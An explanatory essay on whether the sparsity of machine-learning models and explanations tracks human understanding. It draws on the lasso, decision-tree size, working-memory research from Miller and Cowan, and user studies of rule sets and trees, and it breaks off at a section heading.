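# Sparsity as a measure of interpretability, and the evidence that longer explanations can help people

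## What does sparsity mean, and why is it equated with interpretability?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, so they often use sparsity, meaning few active parts, as a substitute. By this measure, a model with five rules is more interpretable than one with fifty, and an explanation with two factors is better than one with twelve. The practice is old in statistics and continues today. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes sparsity as a "classical and powerful technique to enhance interpretability". In some experiments, however, people understood, accepted or trusted larger models and longer explanations more than smaller and shorter ones. How far these findings conflict with the case for sparsity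 depends on what each side measures.

### A loan model and the terms that describe it

A model, in this setting, is a rule that an algorithm has learned from past cases and that turns facts about a new case into an output. The facts are its features. Suppose a lender's model sorts applicants into high and low credit risk by adding up points for three features:

| Feature | Adds points | Adds nothing |
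|---|---|---|
| Housing | Rents (1 point) | Has a mortgage |
| Loan amount | Over $10,000 (2 points) | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Education | High school (1 point) | Bachelor's degree |

A total of 2 or more means high risk. An applicant who rents, left education after high school and wants $15,000 scores 4, so the model classifies her as high risk. The features come from an example in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The points are illustrative and reproduce that example's predictions.

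An explanation is whatever a person sees that is meant to account for the output. It may be the model itself, here the whole table, or a summary such as "high risk because of the size of the loan". Soundness is how accurately an explanation describes the model, and completeness is how much of the model's workings it covers. This summary is sound, because the size of the loan alone brings the total to 2, but it is far from complete.

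Now suppose a loan officer works with the model. Simulatability is how well she can work out the model's output for a given applicant. Comprehensibility is how few mistakes she makes when she applies the model to new cases. With a table this small, anyone who can add will do well on both. Plausibility is how likely she is to accept an explanation as satisfactory or right. A small table doesn't guarantee this, because she may do the arithmetic correctly and still think it absurd that an applicant should lose a point for having a high-school education.

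Trust is her stated confidence in the system. Reliance is acting on its output, whatever she says about trusting it, and over-reliance is following the output when it is wrong. But "trust" is ambiguous. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that it can mean confidence that a model will perform well, ease with a model one understands, or willingness to hand over control. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) add in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may decide not to.

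An officer can therefore follow an explanation, decide correctly with its help, find it convincing, or trust the system, and any one of these can happen without the others. A shorter explanation may make some of them more likely and others less likely.

### Counting the parts of a model

For a linear model, sparsity has an exact definition. The model multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight βⱼ and adds up the results:

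score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

A feature whose weight is zero has no effect on the score. The usual measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero weights, which statisticians write as ‖β‖₀. A smaller number means a sparser model. The lender's model has ‖β‖₀ = 3, and this would still be true if the lender recorded twenty facts about every applicant and seventeen of them had weight zero.

Finding a good sparse model is harder than recognising one. An algorithm could try every subset of the features, but twenty features already have more than a million subsets, and each further feature doubles the number. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed a cheaper method. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. The lasso does the same under a constraint:

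|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ| ≤ t

The analyst chooses the limit t. An equivalent version adds a penalty, λ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|), to the squared errors, which is why people call it the lasso penalty or the L1 penalty. A tighter limit or a larger λ generally leaves fewer features in the model.

Tibshirani uses geometry to explain why limiting the total size of the weights can make some of them exactly zero. If there are two weights, with one plotted on each axis, the pairs that satisfy the constraint fill a square standing on one corner. At each corner, one of the weights is zero. The pairs with equal squared error form ellipses around the unconstrained best answer. The lasso solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the square, and that point is often a corner. Ridge regression, an older method, limits the sum of the squared weights instead, so the allowed pairs fill a circle. Because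 a circle has no corners, ridge regression shrinks the weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero.

When the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, while ridge regression multiplies every weight by the same fraction. Weights of 3, 1 and 0.4 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0 under a lasso that subtracts 0.5; they become 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2 under a ridge regression that halves them. When Tibshirani applied the lasso to prostate cancer data with eight predictors, it kept three: cancer volume, prostate weight, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. He gave two motives for the lasso, accuracy and interpretation, and wrote that analysts with many predictors often want the smaller subset with the strongest effects.

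Trees and rule-based models need other measures of size. Each node of a decision tree tests a condition and sends the case down a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tree's size is its number of nodes or leaves. A decision list is a series of if-then-else rules applied in order, and a decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules that a person can read separately. Their size is the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule. Rudin and colleagues describe algorithms that choose a tree by minimising its average error plus a constant times its number of leaves. On Monk 2, a small benchmark problem, the classic method CART, which grows a tree one split at a time without revising earlier splits, produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69% accuracy on test cases. An algorithm that optimised the whole tree produced one with 9 leaves and 73% accuracy.

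### A short explanation from a long model

All these counts describe a whole model. They are of little use to a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know what decided her own case. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes local from global complexity for rules and trees. Local complexity is the number of conditions in the rule that fires or along the path that the case takes, while global complexity grows with the number of rules, their length and the branching. The two can differ greatly. For example, a balanced binary tree with 1,024 leaves tests only ten conditions for any one applicant.

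Sun and colleagues devised the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), a measure of this decision sparsity that works for any two-way classifier. It compares the applicant with a reference, a typical person whom the model classes as low risk. In the loan example, the reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. One version, SEV⁺, is the smallest number of the reference's features that must change to the applicant's values for the prediction to become high risk. Changing the loan amount alone raises the total from 0 to 2, which is high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. The other version, SEV⁻, is the smallest number of the applicant's features that must change to the reference's values for the prediction to become low risk. A smaller loan lowers her total from 4 to 2, which is still high risk, but a smaller loan and a mortgage lower it to 1, so SEV⁻ is 2. The explanation is that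 the model would have classed her as low risk if she had a smaller loan and a mortgage.

With p features there are 2ᵖ such mixtures of applicant and reference, or eight here. An algorithm searches them one change at a time until the prediction flips.

A model with many features can still have short explanations. If each of the lender's seventeen unused facts is given a weight of 0.01, the model has twenty non-zero weights instead of three. The new weights add at most 0.17 to the score, which is too little to raise a total of 1 to 2, so every decision and both SEVs stay the same. An officer who wants the exact score has a much longer sum to do, but the applicant gets the same two-part explanation as before.

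This pattern often holds on real data, but not always. On a German credit dataset, Sun and colleagues trained three kinds of model that used up to all twenty features, and the average SEV⁻ was between 1.58 and 1.74. On a dataset of home-equity credit lines, it was about 4 for a boosted-tree model. On a dataset for predicting income, a lasso-type model with 88% of its weights at zero had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. A model they trained specifically for short explanations had no zero weights, and its average was 1.00.

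These figures count features and don't measure how well anyone understands the explanations. They also depend on the reference. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old who might learn that fifteen years of credit history instead of three would have changed the decision. This explanation is short and true of the model, but useless, because the applicant would have needed a credit history from the age of six. A one-feature explanation also does little to help an applicant predict the model's output for a neighbour. It helps someone who wants to know about one decision, which is a different need from simulatability.

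A model can also be sparse without giving a concise explanation. In *ConceptTree* (2026), a comparison of classifiers for robotic manipulation, a linear model had few non-zero weights, but each prediction still depended on many small weighted contributions. A path through a tree gave a concise chain of reasons, while the linear model did not. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) addresses a related problem by counting the concepts that contribute to each decision instead of the non-zero weights.

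### Why few parts came to stand for understanding

The best-known reason for equating sparsity with interpretability is that people can handle only a few items at once. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote that sparsity is often a useful measure for structured data "since humans can handle at most 7±2 cognitive entities at once". She cited the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of immediate memory and judgement, and a 2010 paper by Nelson Cowan whose title puts the number at four. Rudin and colleagues (2021) and Sun and colleagues (2024) gave the same reason and also cited Miller. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) gives working memory as a reason to prefer explanations with few concepts, and *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) limits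 its checklists to six rules so that clinicians can memorise them at the bedside.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) and its successor, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), cite Miller only for the idea that explanations should stay within some limit. Both add that one item may be a chunk, meaning several pieces of information that a person handles as one unit. They conclude that only experiments can settle how sparse an explanation should be.

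An explanation can clearly be too long for a person to use. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) compares the size of a language model with how much a person can read. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. A person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so publishing the parameters explains nothing to anybody. This argument rules out explanations that take fourteen years to read, but it doesn't show whether an explanation with eight conditions is worse than one with four.

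Lipton gave a more philosophical reason. He suggested that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate the entire model at once, using the input and parameters to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He observed that this fits the common claim that lasso models are more interpretable than dense ones. Advocates of simple models less readily quote his conclusion that no type of model is interpretable in itself. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. On Lipton's account, transparency in this sense depends on the model's size, and he left the meaning of "reasonable" time to judgement.

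Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer the explanation that assumes less, also favours simple models. So does its modern statistical form, the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the model itself and of the data described with its help. But Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, show that "simple" has two meanings. A model has parsimony by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as variables, causes or mechanisms, and parsimony by constraints if it has little flexibility, so that it could fit only a narrow range of possible data.

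A model's number of parts and its flexibility often increase together. When an analyst adds a variable to a regression and estimates its weight from the data, the model gains a part and becomes more flexible. But a model can have many parts and no flexibility if none of them can be adjusted, as in a lender's checklist of twenty items, each worth exactly one point, with a cut-off fixed in advance. Dubova and colleagues give the opposite case, a non-linear model with a single parameter that can trace almost any pattern, even the outline of an elephant.

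The two meanings support different conclusions. Description length is a form of constraint, and the statistical case for it is mostly about prediction, because an inflexible model is less likely to mistake noise for a pattern. Claims about human understanding are mostly about the number of components. Someone who uses Occam's razor to argue that people will understand the shorter model has moved from a claim about prediction to one about understanding. Dubova and colleagues accept that having few components can make a model easier to understand, but conclude that parsimony is not a reliable proxy for ease of understanding. They cite a 2012 study in which academic economists drew faulty inferences from a regression with one variable and did not notice.

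A small model may also misrepresent the world. Dubova and colleagues mention an analysis of LEGO prices in which the link between a set's price and the minimum age on the box was positive, negative or null, depending on whether the model included the number and weight of the pieces. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) recommends sparsity only if the practitioner believes the real relationship depends on only a few signals.

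The last reason is convenience. An algorithm can minimise a count of weights or leaves directly, whereas minimising a loan officer's confusion would require an experiment at every step. The count can serve as the penalty in the standard objective, which is average error plus a constant times a penalty, and researchers can use it to rank methods without recruiting anyone. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) shows both the appeal and the drawback. It uses the number of components as a proxy for the effort of auditing a model, and by that count its method, with 120 components on average, is level with an older one called RuleFit, with 131. But the paper acknowledges that this count ignores the three or four conditions that each RuleFit rule typically contains.

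A count also doesn't measure soundness, or how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reduces learned equations for financial decisions to scorecards and simple tallies, and finds that a simpler rule can still classify well even when it no longer reproduces the original model. In work on neural networks, Zhang and Wang (2026) hold in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that people can use an explanation only when few features are active per input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), however, acknowledges that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability".

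### The case for sparsity at its strongest

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist most closely associated with sparse models, treats sparsity as only one part of interpretability. She defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand, and the right constraints differ from one field to the next. Sparsity is usually one of them for tabular data, where each column has its own meaning, such as age or number of past defaults. It makes no sense for the pixels of a photograph, since nobody would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only five pixels. Rudin and colleagues write that people who build models "would not *equate* interpretability with sparsity", and they grant that the sparser model is not always the more interpretable one. For loans, they suggest several small models that feed into a larger one, with one for the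 length of a credit history, say, and another for past defaults.

The case for sparsity is strong there, and most of it doesn't depend on Miller. A person can check all of a sparse model, spot a wrong entry, and ask what would happen if one input changed. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, she notes, more than half of all forms contain a mistake. (The figure is about 73% for 130 independent entries, compared with about 5% for five.) The extra inputs don't seem to improve accuracy, because a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is about equally accurate.

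Rudin suspects that such cases are common. Many models often fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one is simple. If a lender or a court chooses a complicated model when a sparse one predicts as well, it gets more errors and a model that is harder to check, with no benefit in return. Some settings require a sparse model because a doctor or a police officer may have to memorize it.

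The opposing view is that the number of parts is a poor guide to what people understand or accept. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) argues that a transparent model may still be incomprehensible, and that some models whose parts can be examined one at a time remain interpretable at any size, with certain caveats. On this view, a longer explanation can supply context and reasons that a shorter one omits, and only experiments with people can show when these additions help them follow a model, make good decisions, or judge correctly how far to trust it.

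## Does Miller's seven plus or minus two limit how long an explanation can be?

Advocates of sparsity usually cite George Miller for the claim that people can handle only about seven things at once. Sun and colleagues therefore want explanations of no more than five to seven features, and their algorithm can stop searching at that depth. But the evidence Miller reviewed in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) came from experiments on tones, tastes, digits and lists of words, none of which tested whether people understood something they had read.

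### Two limits near seven

Miller discussed a limit on judgement and a limit on memory. The limit on judgement is how many values of a single quality, such as pitch, people can reliably identify. In one experiment, the psychologist Irwin Pollack played one tone at a time and asked listeners to identify it by number. They never confused the tones when there were two or three and rarely did when there were four, but they often did when there were five or more.

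Miller measured this performance in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each doubling of the alternatives adds another bit, so eight alternatives take three bits. The listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, however many tones Pollack used. That is equivalent to sorting tones into about six classes without error. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for saltiness. The average across all the qualities Miller surveyed was 2.6 bits, which he equated with about 6.5 categories, and the range was 3 to 15 categories.

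This limit applies to judging one quality at a time. In another experiment, the tones varied in six qualities at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, and listeners could distinguish about 150 kinds. They judged each quality less accurately, but the extra qualities helped them identify far more tones.

The limit on memory is the longest list that people can repeat after hearing it once. Miller first supposed that this limit, too, would be a fixed number of bits. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits and people can repeat about seven of them, which makes 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a thousand carries about 10 bits, so a 23-bit limit would allow only two or three words. People managed about five words, but only about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. The number of items changed much less than the amount of information in them, so Miller concluded that immediate memory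 holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, however much information each contains.

Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the two limits as one process, and he suspected that the recurring seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". The two topics shared a paper largely because he was invited to give a talk. He first replied that he was working on "two totally unrelated projects", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Miller's Tale*.

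### How eleven letters become three items

Much of Miller's paper is about how people get round the limit on memory. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) gives the example of the letters AWOLNASAMIA. Eleven separate letters are too many for most people to repeat after one hearing. Someone who notices AWOL, NASA and MIA can remember three chunks instead and still recover every letter, but a person who has never met these abbreviations still has eleven letters to remember.

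Miller called this regrouping recoding, and he showed how it works with binary digits:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original list, 18 items | 101000100111001110 |
| Group in threes | 101 000 100 111 001 110 |
| Rename each group, 6 items | 5 0 4 7 1 6 |

Sidney Smith taught schemes of this kind to twenty people. After five or ten minutes of study, they could all repeat more binary digits than before, but fewer than predicted. This was apparently because they lost part of the next group while translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

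### From seven chunks to four

Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, later argued that people can hold only three to five chunks, about four on average. He attributed the traditional seven partly to grouping and rehearsal. A person who recalls eight items may be silently repeating five of them while holding only three in the focus of attention. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that made these strategies difficult, for example by showing many items very briefly or by making people repeat an irrelevant word throughout.

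One widely used test shows a group of coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then a blank screen, then the squares again. The participant says whether one particular square has changed colour. Cowan estimated capacity, k, with this formula:

k = N × (H + C − 1)

N is the number of squares, H is the share of changes the participant detects, and C is the share of unchanged squares she correctly calls unchanged. If N is 8 and both H and C are 75%, then k is 8 × 0.5, or 4. She would get those scores if she remembered four squares and guessed about the other four, getting half of those right.

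Psychologists still disagree about how much working memory can hold. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared Cowan's four with a rival theory that puts adult capacity at up to seven. Supporters of the rival theory use a task in which people learn which key to press for each of nine visual features, then respond to figures that combine several of them. This task gave an estimate about one unit higher than a task using briefly shown squares. Morra and colleagues suggest that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that people use one unit of it to carry out the squares task. People normally have more than five seconds to read an explanation, and the study also found that estimated capacity rose when the squares stayed on screen for five seconds instead of 120 milliseconds, probably because people had time to group them.

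### How many variables people can relate at once

Remembering four things is different from working out how they affect one another. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how well people do the latter, using graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference may be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If the difference in preference between carrot and chocolate also depends on whether the cakes have icing, three variables interact.

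The participants were 30 academics and graduate students experienced with this type of data. They saw a bar graph beside an incomplete description and had to complete the description to match the graph. To separate complexity from quantity, the researchers kept the amount of text and the number of bars as equal as they could. For instance, they compared one three-way interaction, shown with eight bars, with a pair of two-way interactions that used eight bars in total.

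In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Confidence fell too. A typical comment about the four-way problems was: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that people can relate about four variables at once, at most. The sample of thirty was small, but the researchers had chosen the participants for their expertise, so most users of a loan model would probably not do better.

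### The argument from Miller to sparsity

To get from these experiments to a preference for sparse explanations, one needs several further assumptions. Written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once.
2. To use an explanation, a person must hold its parts in memory.
3. She must hold all of them at the same time.
4. Each feature, condition or rule counts as one item.
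5. Therefore people cannot properly use an explanation with more than about seven parts.
6. Below that limit, an explanation with fewer parts is always easier to use.
7. Therefore the sparsest explanation is the most interpretable.

Cowan's revision lowers the number in the first premise from seven to four but leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. If anything, the lower number strengthens the conclusion. The argument's problems are in its other premises.

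A loan officer with a points table on her screen doesn't have to remember it. She can read the row for housing, then the row for education, and go back to either if she loses her place. Cowan left out experiments in which the items stay visible during recall, because participants can then fill their memory, report what is in it and fill it again. We can therefore infer little from his estimate of four about how long a text can be if it stays in view.

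Miller objected to this use of his work. In 1998 Mark Halpern, an editor of technical documentation, wrote to him because a director had ruled that lists should have no more than seven or perhaps nine items. Miller replied that neither of his limits had "anything to do with a person's capacity to comprehend printed text". The statistician and designer Edward Tufte published the reply in *The magical number seven, plus or minus two* (2003).

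Some explanations have to be used from memory, such as a scoring rule that a doctor applies at the bedside. Even these can have more than seven items, because the span of immediate memory is only what people can repeat after a single hearing. With practice, people can memorize longer lists, such as the alphabet. A short rule is still quicker to learn, which is a good reason to keep it short.

People also don't need all the parts of an explanation at once. Someone using a decision set can check one rule and move on to the next if it doesn't apply. With a checklist of twenty items, each worth one point, she only has to remember the running total and her place on the list. *Planning Following Stroke* calls this segmentation, in which people split a task into smaller steps and deal with them one at a time. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, which examines how researchers measure the difficulty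 of controlling a complex system, argues that counting all the system's variables is misleading because only the information a person has to process in parallel adds to the relevant kind of complexity.

A chunk can contain several features, and how features group into chunks depends on the person. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker associations to the other chunks in use. An experienced loan officer may treat a short credit history, a small deposit and no previous mortgage as one chunk, "first-time buyer", while an applicant may see three unrelated facts. A count of non-zero weights is the same for both. Cowan cites chess research in which experts differed from other players in the size of their chunks but not in the number. Gilchrist describes measuring chunks as an unresolved problem even in psychology.

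Bundling features together can shorten an explanation, but it can also hide useful information. *Planning Following Stroke* uses the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. A driver can read it from a dial as a single quantity, but the dial doesn't show how the speed would change if the same journey took longer. Similarly, a loan applicant who sees only a ratio of debt to income cannot tell which of the two figures caused the problem. New concepts also take effort to learn and apply, and they slowed people down in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

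Finally, a limit on capacity doesn't show that fewer items are always better below the limit. In one experiment Miller cites, people saw patterns of dots flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second and counted up to five or six without error, so reducing five dots to two would not have improved accuracy. Halford, Baker and colleagues did find a decline before the point of failure, since four-way interactions were harder than three-way ones. Fewer variables can therefore be better below the limit when a person must relate them to one another. But the task was designed so that people couldn't easily split it up, and the result doesn't extend to every list of features.

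### What the limits do support

A defender of sparsity has a good argument even without the claim about memory span. People reading text on a screen don't have to store its parts in memory, but they still have to compare and combine them. This uses working memory, the small store in which people keep information while they work on it. The participants who failed at five-way interactions had the graph and the description to refer to. Graeme Halford, who led that study, warned that overloaded workers may simplify a task by leaving out some factors, and so may make the wrong decision. An officer under time pressure could do the same with a long explanation, considering only the two reasons she happened to connect.

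In *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) found that people can miss relationships even in a very small display. Each participant had 15 seconds to find at least two interesting patterns in a simple bar graph. Every graph contained something implausible, such as a burger with fries that had fewer calories than the burger alone, or a phone battery that lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls. Both graphs had only four bars. When the two relevant bars were apart, 54% of participants missed the oddity in the burger graph and 58% missed it in the phone graph. When the same bars were side by side, 24% and 32% missed it.

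Four values are within even Cowan's limit, so the failures count against the idea that visible information is automatically usable. But they don't quite vindicate sparsity. The participants were looking for interesting patterns rather than the answer to a particular question, and they described what they had seen after the graph had disappeared. Both layouts also had the same number of bars, and moving two bars together roughly halved the failures.

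The defensible limit is therefore on how many things a person has to relate in one step, and a count of parts measures that poorly. A model with only five features can be much harder to grasp than the twenty-item checklist if each feature's effect depends on the other four, because each checklist item adds its point regardless of the others. The task also matters. An officer who wants the output for one applicant can follow one path through a decision tree, testing one condition at a time, and a fairly long path need not overload her. If she wants to know when a larger loan makes an applicant riskier, she has to compare several paths and work out which conditions change the answer, which is easier when only a few conditions interact.

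## Are shorter explanations easier to follow?

Researchers have tested this directly by asking people to apply explanations of different sizes, in the form of trees, rules, charts or lists of visual concepts. They recorded how many answers were right, how long people took and how hard they found the task. People usually took longer over larger explanations and found them harder, but they did not consistently make more mistakes. The extra time often depended more on how much of an explanation a person had to use than on its total size.

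### Tables, trees and the depth of a question

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested these formats on business students who had never used such models. The students classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and the students' confidence in their answers. The results favoured decision tables, which list combinations of conditions so that each case matches exactly one entry. A table, a tree and a set of rules can all express the same model, so a count of rules or leaves does not capture the format, which also affects how easily people can use the model.

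In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) varied the shape of classification trees. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and insect, using facts such as whether the animal has feathers. The 69 participants were data-mining researchers, computer science students and other IT specialists. Fifty-two of them answered all 98 questions, and the other 17 did only the first task, classifying an animal. In the other tasks, people worked out which facts would have to change to put the animal in a different class, checked a statement against the tree, or looked for a property that is rare within a class, such as being unable to fly among birds.

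Piltaver and colleagues found that question depth, which is how far down the tree a person has to read to find the answer, had the strongest influence. They compared deeper and shallower questions about trees with the same number of leaves and the same branching. In the classification task, people took significantly longer over the deeper question in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated it significantly harder in 16. Extra leaves also added time and difficulty, but not when the answer was near the top. A loan officer would therefore have little trouble using a large tree for an applicant whose result is reached after two conditions.

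Accuracy changed much less. People classified 97.6% of the animals correctly, and neither deeper questions nor larger trees made a difference. In the other tasks they made more mistakes on deeper questions, but the differences were not statistically significant. The hardest task was finding a rare property, which people got right 73% of the time. This task requires at least scanning the whole tree, and the number of leaves mattered more than in the other tasks. Experience also helped, as the data-mining researchers got 89% of these questions right and the students 64%.

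The participants also rated eleven whole trees for comprehensibility. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, compared with 0.57 for the depth of the tree. Over 90% found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. The number of leaves therefore predicts well how hard a small tree looks, but how long someone takes to use it also depends on what they want to find out.

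### Food and medicine for aliens

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined in more detail which kinds of complexity make a decision set hard to use. The researchers, from Harvard and Google, wrote the rules by hand but told participants that a machine-learning system had learned them by studying aliens. The rules gave each alien's food preferences in one domain and its medical treatment in the other. Participants couldn't answer from what they already knew about food or medicine, and each question involved a different alien. An on-screen dictionary listed, for example, which foods were grains and which drugs were antibiotics.

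Each participant did three tasks:

- **Simulation:** given the rules and some facts about the alien, choose a food or drug that the system would recommend.
- **Verification:** given a recommendation as well, decide whether it agrees with the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether the answer would change if one of the facts about the alien were different.

The researchers varied three kinds of complexity: size (the number of lines and the number of terms in each rule's output), repetition (how often the same input conditions appeared in the rules), and the number of new concepts, which they called cognitive chunks. In an example from their earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, one line defines "windy" as "coughing or checking the news", and a later rule specifies what to feed the alien if it is windy and the weekend. This chunk is explicit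 because it has a name. In the implicit version, the later rule contains the whole phrase "coughing or checking the news", so nobody has to look up a definition.

The researchers ran six experiments, one for each combination of three kinds of complexity and two domains. They recruited 150 people for each, 900 in total, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept 52 to 70 people per experiment, 367 in total. The table gives their regression estimates of the extra time due to each kind of complexity, as a range across the two domains. The last column multiplies these estimates by the largest increase in complexity the researchers tested.

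| What increased | Extra seconds for each one | Largest increase tested | Predicted extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1.0–1.2 | 2 to 10 | 8–9 |
| Terms in each output | 1.6–2.4 | 2 to 5 | 5–7 |
| Chunks | 5.9–6.0 | 1 to 5 | 24 |
| Repetitions of an input | 0.9–1.9 | 2 to 5 | 3–6 |

Each extra line added just over a second, and each extra chunk added about six seconds. Going from 1 chunk to 5 therefore added nearly three times as much time as going from 2 lines to 10. The effect of chunks was statistically significant in both domains. The effects of lines and output terms were significant in only one, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither.

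However, an extra line mostly gave participants more text to search, while an extra chunk added a step of reasoning. Someone looking for the right rule could skip a line on seeing that its conditions didn't apply, but the researchers designed the questions so that people needed every chunk to reach the answer. This difference fits the finding about trees, where reading further down a path mattered more than having other branches on the screen.

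The exact times are less certain. In the 2018 study, the group recruited 600 people, kept 70 to 88 per experiment, and gave them only the verification task. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, roughly three times as much as in 2019, and each extra chunk added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. At those rates, going from 2 to 10 lines adds 26 to 30 seconds, and going from 1 to 5 chunks adds 18 to 34. Extra lines and chunks added time in both studies, but a chunk added six times as much as a line only in the 2019 study.

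The type of question mattered as much as the size of the explanation. In the 2019 experiments on size, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer a counterfactual question than a simulation question, a bigger difference than eight extra lines were predicted to make. They also got significantly more of the counterfactual questions wrong. A rejected applicant who asks whether a smaller loan would have changed the decision is asking a counterfactual question.

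Participants' difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times. On a scale from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard), eight extra lines raised the predicted rating by about 0.4, and four extra chunks raised it by 0.7 to 1. Lage and colleagues warn that participants may have disliked slow questions because they received a fixed $3 for the study, so working faster meant earning more per hour.

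### Why naming a concept slowed people down

The researchers expected explicit chunks to help, because a name can replace a long phrase. But people answered faster when the chunks had no names and the rules repeated the full phrase, by 8 to 13 seconds in 2019 and 12 to 15 seconds in 2018. Naming the chunks shortened the rules but added lines of definitions, and people had to find the definition, apply it and return to the rule. Lage and colleagues suggest that this made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

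In Miller's account of memory, chunks are useful because the person already knows them. The names in the experiments were also unfamiliar, since participants didn't know beforehand that a coughing alien is "windy". Each named chunk appeared only twice in the rules of the 2019 experiment, so they had little chance to learn it. A loan officer who uses the term "first-time buyer" every day might well be faster with it than with the three conditions it stands for. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made them faster.

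So an algorithm that shortens rules by inventing concepts can make them harder to use. A measure that counts the conditions in each rule would rate the shorter rules as more interpretable, even though people would have to do more work to reach the answer.

### Why people took longer but made no more mistakes

None of the three kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy in the 2019 experiments. The estimated effects of the number of lines were close to zero and, if anything, slightly positive. But the design made errors less likely to appear, so these results don't show that people are as accurate with ten lines as with two.

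The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. Participants could therefore handle a longer set of rules by taking more time, and Lage and colleagues think this is why they saw the effect in response times instead of errors. In the pilot studies for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the fuller report on the same experiments, accuracy was much lower when the researchers asked people to answer quickly or set a time limit. As time ran out, people tended to guess instead of leaving a question unanswered. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might therefore make mistakes with rules that she could apply correctly if she had more time.

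The exclusions also limit the result. Participants had up to two sets of three practice questions, and the researchers analysed only those who got every question in one set right. They did this partly to remove people who were rushing through for the money, but it also removed people who found the rules too hard. They excluded more than half of the 900 participants, nearly all for failing the practice questions. The experiments therefore measured the effect of longer explanations only on people who could apply a decision set after a short tutorial. People who couldn't may include many of those a lender rejects. With 52 to 70 people in each experiment, the researchers could also have missed a small effect.

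The 2018 study did find significant effects on accuracy in the medical domain, where people made more mistakes as the number of lines rose and fewer as the number of chunks rose. The researchers suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people think more slowly and carefully, while others lead to errors. They could not test this, and the 2019 experiments did not reproduce either effect.

### What counts as a part of a chart

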